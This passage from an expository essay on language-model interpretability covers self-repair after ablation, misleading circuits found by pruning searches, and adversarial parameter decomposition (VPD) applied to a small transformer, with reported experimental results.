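Khemais also tested the theory on small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions were less accurate where components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Components interact partly because an MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in its layer, so removing a head also changes the MLP's output.

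### Self-repair in language models

When parts of a real language model are removed, the remaining parts often make up for some of the damage. Oskin measured this in a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. A logit is a sum of contributions from components, so one can calculate how far it should fall when some of them are removed. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47% of the calculated amount, because the remaining components changed their outputs and made up the rest. Each component was one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head, which is much smaller than the whole heads that most such studies remove.

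Oskin also found a lot of redundancy. He looked for small sets of components that still produced the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The median set had eight components out of 46,080, while eight random components did not work for any of the 115 predictions tested. Starting the search from a different place often led to a different set, and in a fifth of cases the two sets had no components in common.

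A backup component is hard to find by removing components one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows this in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, where earlier work had identified three main name-copying heads and eight backups. Ranking the other heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the three main heads first and ranking the others by how much their importance grew raised the score to 0.94.

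*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates several sources of repair. When ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier text) were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost margin for the right answer. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this. The remainder came from copy-suppressing heads, which pushed less against the answer, and from the final normalisation. Repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when its heads were still active but had their weights rounded to four bits, so it is not just a side effect of setting things to zero.

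*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of the compensating heads already push against the answer in the intact model, and that they push less when the push in favour of the answer weakens. "Repair" may therefore be the wrong word for part of the compensation. On the Mary-and-John task, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed law were heads that already opposed the answer in this way.

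The distinction matters for removing single weights, which none of these experiments did. A backup that turns on only after heavy damage would probably not respond to the loss of one weight, but a counterweight that responds in proportion to the damage would cancel the same fraction of a small loss as of a large one. If such counterweights are common, removing single weights consistently underestimates how much each weight contributes.

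### Finding a small network inside a large one

Reading the weights directly would avoid the side effects of ablation, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that one matrix alone isn't enough to identify what a transformer computes. They compare a transformer of *L* layers with a wider one of 4*L* layers whose weights are random. With high probability, one can make the random transformer approximate the first just by setting some of its weights to zero.

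The construction prunes a random transformer so that half of its layers approximate a target model and the other half pass their input along almost unchanged. These pass-through layers can be anywhere, so for any matrix, one can make two pruned transformers that are identical in that matrix but approximate different models. Someone who saw only that matrix couldn't tell which model the transformer approximates.

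The theorem shows that such transformers exist, not that training produces them. It also concerns reading weights rather than ablating them. Ablation measures a weight's effect by running the whole network, so removing the same weight from the two transformers could have different effects. The result is more troubling for circuit searches, because if deleting weights can turn a random network into nearly any smaller one, finding a subnetwork that does a task is weak evidence that the original network did the task that way.

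Drori's experiments show that this is a practical problem in weight-sparse models. The circuit of about 30 nodes described earlier got more than 95% of the answers right on the nonsense task, which the model had never learned. The search had built a solution out of parts that the model used for something else.

Circuits for real tasks had similar problems. In the intact model, one attention head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, as one would expect if it supplied the information needed to predict "he" or "she". In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to all tokens, which worked only because the search had kept nodes that were almost inactive except at names. Another node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. A third was positive on male names in the original but negative on female names after pruning.

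The clearest failure was in generalisation. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders. In those sentences, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the same correct answer as choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second.

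The intact model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of those with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

Normalisation also helped the search find misleadingly small circuits. Deleting most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation magnifies what is left. A few nodes that each contributed little in the original model can therefore determine the model's answer. When Drori kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. This improved generalisation in one model but made it worse in another, so normalisation was not the only problem.

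These results don't undermine the claim that removing $W_{\text{in}}[690, 1203]$ changes predictions at "import". The failures come from deleting nearly everything and searching for whatever still works. Such a search can delete important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, like the two weights in the cancelling network. Removing one weight involves no such search and leaves the rest of the model close to its normal state.

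The results give a reason not to assume that a circuit assembled from weights with good rules works like the full model. They also suggest how a rule for a single weight could generalise badly. If two properties always occur together in the test text, a rule can be based on the wrong one and still pass on every held-out slice.

### Learning the units

Parameter decomposition is based on the view that a model's individual weights are the wrong units of explanation. It splits the model's parameters into learned components that add up to the original parameters. In recent versions, the basic piece is a rank-one matrix, $u v^T$, whose output is the vector *u* scaled by how strongly the input points in the direction *v*.

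The pentagon from the first section shows why this might help. Detecting one feature took two weights that meant nothing separately, and a single rank-one component can contain both. Rotating the residual stream also rotates such a component with it, so the component's function stays the same.

The method has gone through three main versions. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), each component covered the whole model and so took as much memory as the model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) used rank-one pieces of individual matrices and tested them with random partial ablations. Both were applied mainly to toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which was developed at the interpretability company Goodfire with outside collaborators.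 VPD adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and it is the first version to decompose a whole language model.

VPD writes each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta,$$

where Δ is whatever the pieces fail to account for. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents, because several of them in different matrices may belong to one mechanism. A second neural network looks at the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every position. A value of 0 means that one can weaken or remove the subcomponent there without changing the output. A value of 1 means that it has to stay.

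To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number *m* between *g* and 1, runs the model and measures the KL divergence from the original output. It chooses some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the combination that increases the divergence most. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importance values to keep this divergence small with as few important subcomponents as possible at each position.

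The output must therefore survive the removal of any combination of unimportant parts, which is stricter than surviving the removal of all of them at once. The two toy networks show the difference. The table treats each weight as a separate component and shows which sets of important weights would be acceptable inside a string.

| Weights marked important | Versions that must give the original output | Backup network | Cancelling network |
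|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither weight, either one alone, both | fails | fails |
| First only | first alone, both | passes | fails |
| Both | both | passes | passes |

In the cancelling network, both weights have to count as important, even though removing them together leaves the predictions unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same case to explain this requirement. In the backup network, only one weight has to count as important, and it can be either. This is better than single ablation, which detects neither weight, but it doesn't reveal that the other weight is a backup.

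VPD can also combine the two weights, which is an advantage of learned units. In the cancelling network, a combined component reads the difference between *a* and *b*. This difference is always zero, so the component never affects the output and its importance is 0 everywhere, which correctly describes the pair. In the backup network, a combined component reads the sum of the channels. The neuron stays off as long as this component has at least half its strength, so its importance can be 0.5. If the weights were kept separate, one of them would need an importance of 1, so the pressure to keep importance low favours combining them.

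### Why the parts should add up

The strict requirement is meant to let explanations of individual predictions combine into an explanation of the whole model. Suppose the components in $S_1$ are important for one text and those in $S_2$ are important for another. The union of the two sets contains everything important for each text, plus some components that should not affect the model's output on that text. A model containing only the union should therefore reproduce both outputs.

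Without this requirement, a decomposition could produce the right outputs without revealing anything about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component produces the right output on its own text and counts as unimportant on all the others. With only the important component on, the output would always be right, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. Turning on some of the supposedly unimportant components exposes the problem because they interfere with the output.

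Rules for single weights have no such guarantee, but one could test whether the weights' effects add by switching off every weight with a passing rule wherever that rule is false, all in the same run. If the effects add, the model should lose no more than the sum of what the individual rules miss. A much larger loss would suggest interactions that the single-weight tests did not detect. Repeating this with random subsets of the weights would make it harder for errors to cancel, and each repetition needs only one more pass over the text.

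It is less clear how strict the robustness requirement should be. Models contain many accidental connections that do little harm individually, but an adversary can combine them into a large error. Requiring robustness to every combination could therefore rule out a good decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone would realistically want to perform, though they have no fully satisfying answer.

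### Results for a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer dense transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. The model is close in size to Pythia-70m and was trained on a subset of the same text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were ever used, and an average of 205 were important at any one position.

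The next table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model without the leftover Δ. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Setting of the subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths between *g* and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each at strength *g* | 2.99 | 9% |

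A rise of 0.28 nats takes the model back to where it was after 9% of its training. The decomposition also falls far short of its own strict requirement. When an adversary searched for damaging ablations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of these subcomponents are therefore essential.

Many subcomponents seem to have a clear meaning. One responds to the word "it", and others to line breaks or unclosed angle brackets. In a broader test, a language model was given several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. When very low importance values were ignored, VPD did about as well as transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs.

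This result can't be compared directly with the one for Pythia-70m, where only 0.4% of single weights passed robustly, because the odd-one-out test is much easier. It checks whether the texts have something in common, and doesn't require a written rule that accounts for three quarters of an effect on new text.

The units are also much larger. In this model, a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers and a subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536. The roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they replace. The decomposition doesn't make the model as a whole much shorter to describe, but it reduces how much of the model one has to consider for a single prediction.

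One example suggests that the effects of removing learned parts can be close to additive. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The single removals lower the bracket's log-odds, which is its score minus the combined score of all other tokens, by 1.86 and 1.32. These drops sum to 3.19 before rounding, and removing both subcomponents lowers the log-odds by 3.22. So on this prompt, the two subcomponents don't noticeably back each other up or cancel each other out.

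For "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895 when everything else was off. When an adversary could choose which of the other parts to turn on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 subcomponents, many of which are presumably needed to suppress other predictions. Oskin's sets of eight components might fail in the same way, since he tested them only with everything else at the position off.

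Subcomponents also give more information than weights about what a part does, because each has an output direction. Bushnaq and colleagues took one that was important at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues admit to choosing a favourable case. Still, the edit tests a claim about what the subcomponent does, a kind of claim that a rule about positions can't provide.

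### Which unit is the right one?

A defender of single-weight explanations can reply that learned components may reflect how they were trained. Oskin objects more generally that an explainer fitted to a model is a second model, which one has to understand before it can explain the first. VPD depends on a transformer that predicts importance and on a training objective with five terms. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that these terms are the best choice. Different terms might produce different components, but the model's weights don't depend on the method used to explain them.

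Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this objection. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders used more units when more were available. So VPD doesn't just divide the model as finely as it can. But a stable number of subcomponents doesn't show that they are the same ones each time, and all these runs used the same kind of objective.

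VPD rewards subcomponents for being important at few positions, so it might split a mechanism that is active almost all the time into pieces that look specialised. Some of the mechanisms that people most want to understand may be of this kind, such as whatever keeps a chatbot in character throughout a conversation. VPD doesn't always split them. It found two subcomponents that are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions and together make attention heads attend to recent tokens. The coverage cap in the test for single weights would rule out both.

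Treating single weights as units also depends on a training objective. They are plausible units in a sparse model because training forced nearly all the other weights to zero. In a dense model, a rotation can change almost every weight without changing the model's behaviour, so the fact that the weights are "really there" is a weaker reason to treat them as units. Sparse training builds the preferred units into a new model that needs much more compute, while VPD looks for units in an existing model. Sparse training is therefore not an option for someone who wants to explain an existing dense model.

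Two experiments would help settle the dispute. The first would test VPD's subcomponents the same way as the weights, by ablating each one, writing a rule for where it matters and scoring the rule on fresh text. The second would run VPD on a weight-sparse model. A matrix with only one nonzero entry has rank one, so VPD could use single weights as its subcomponents. If it mostly did, that would be good evidence that single weights are the right units in sparse models. If it kept combining weights, the combinations would show which ones need a joint explanation.
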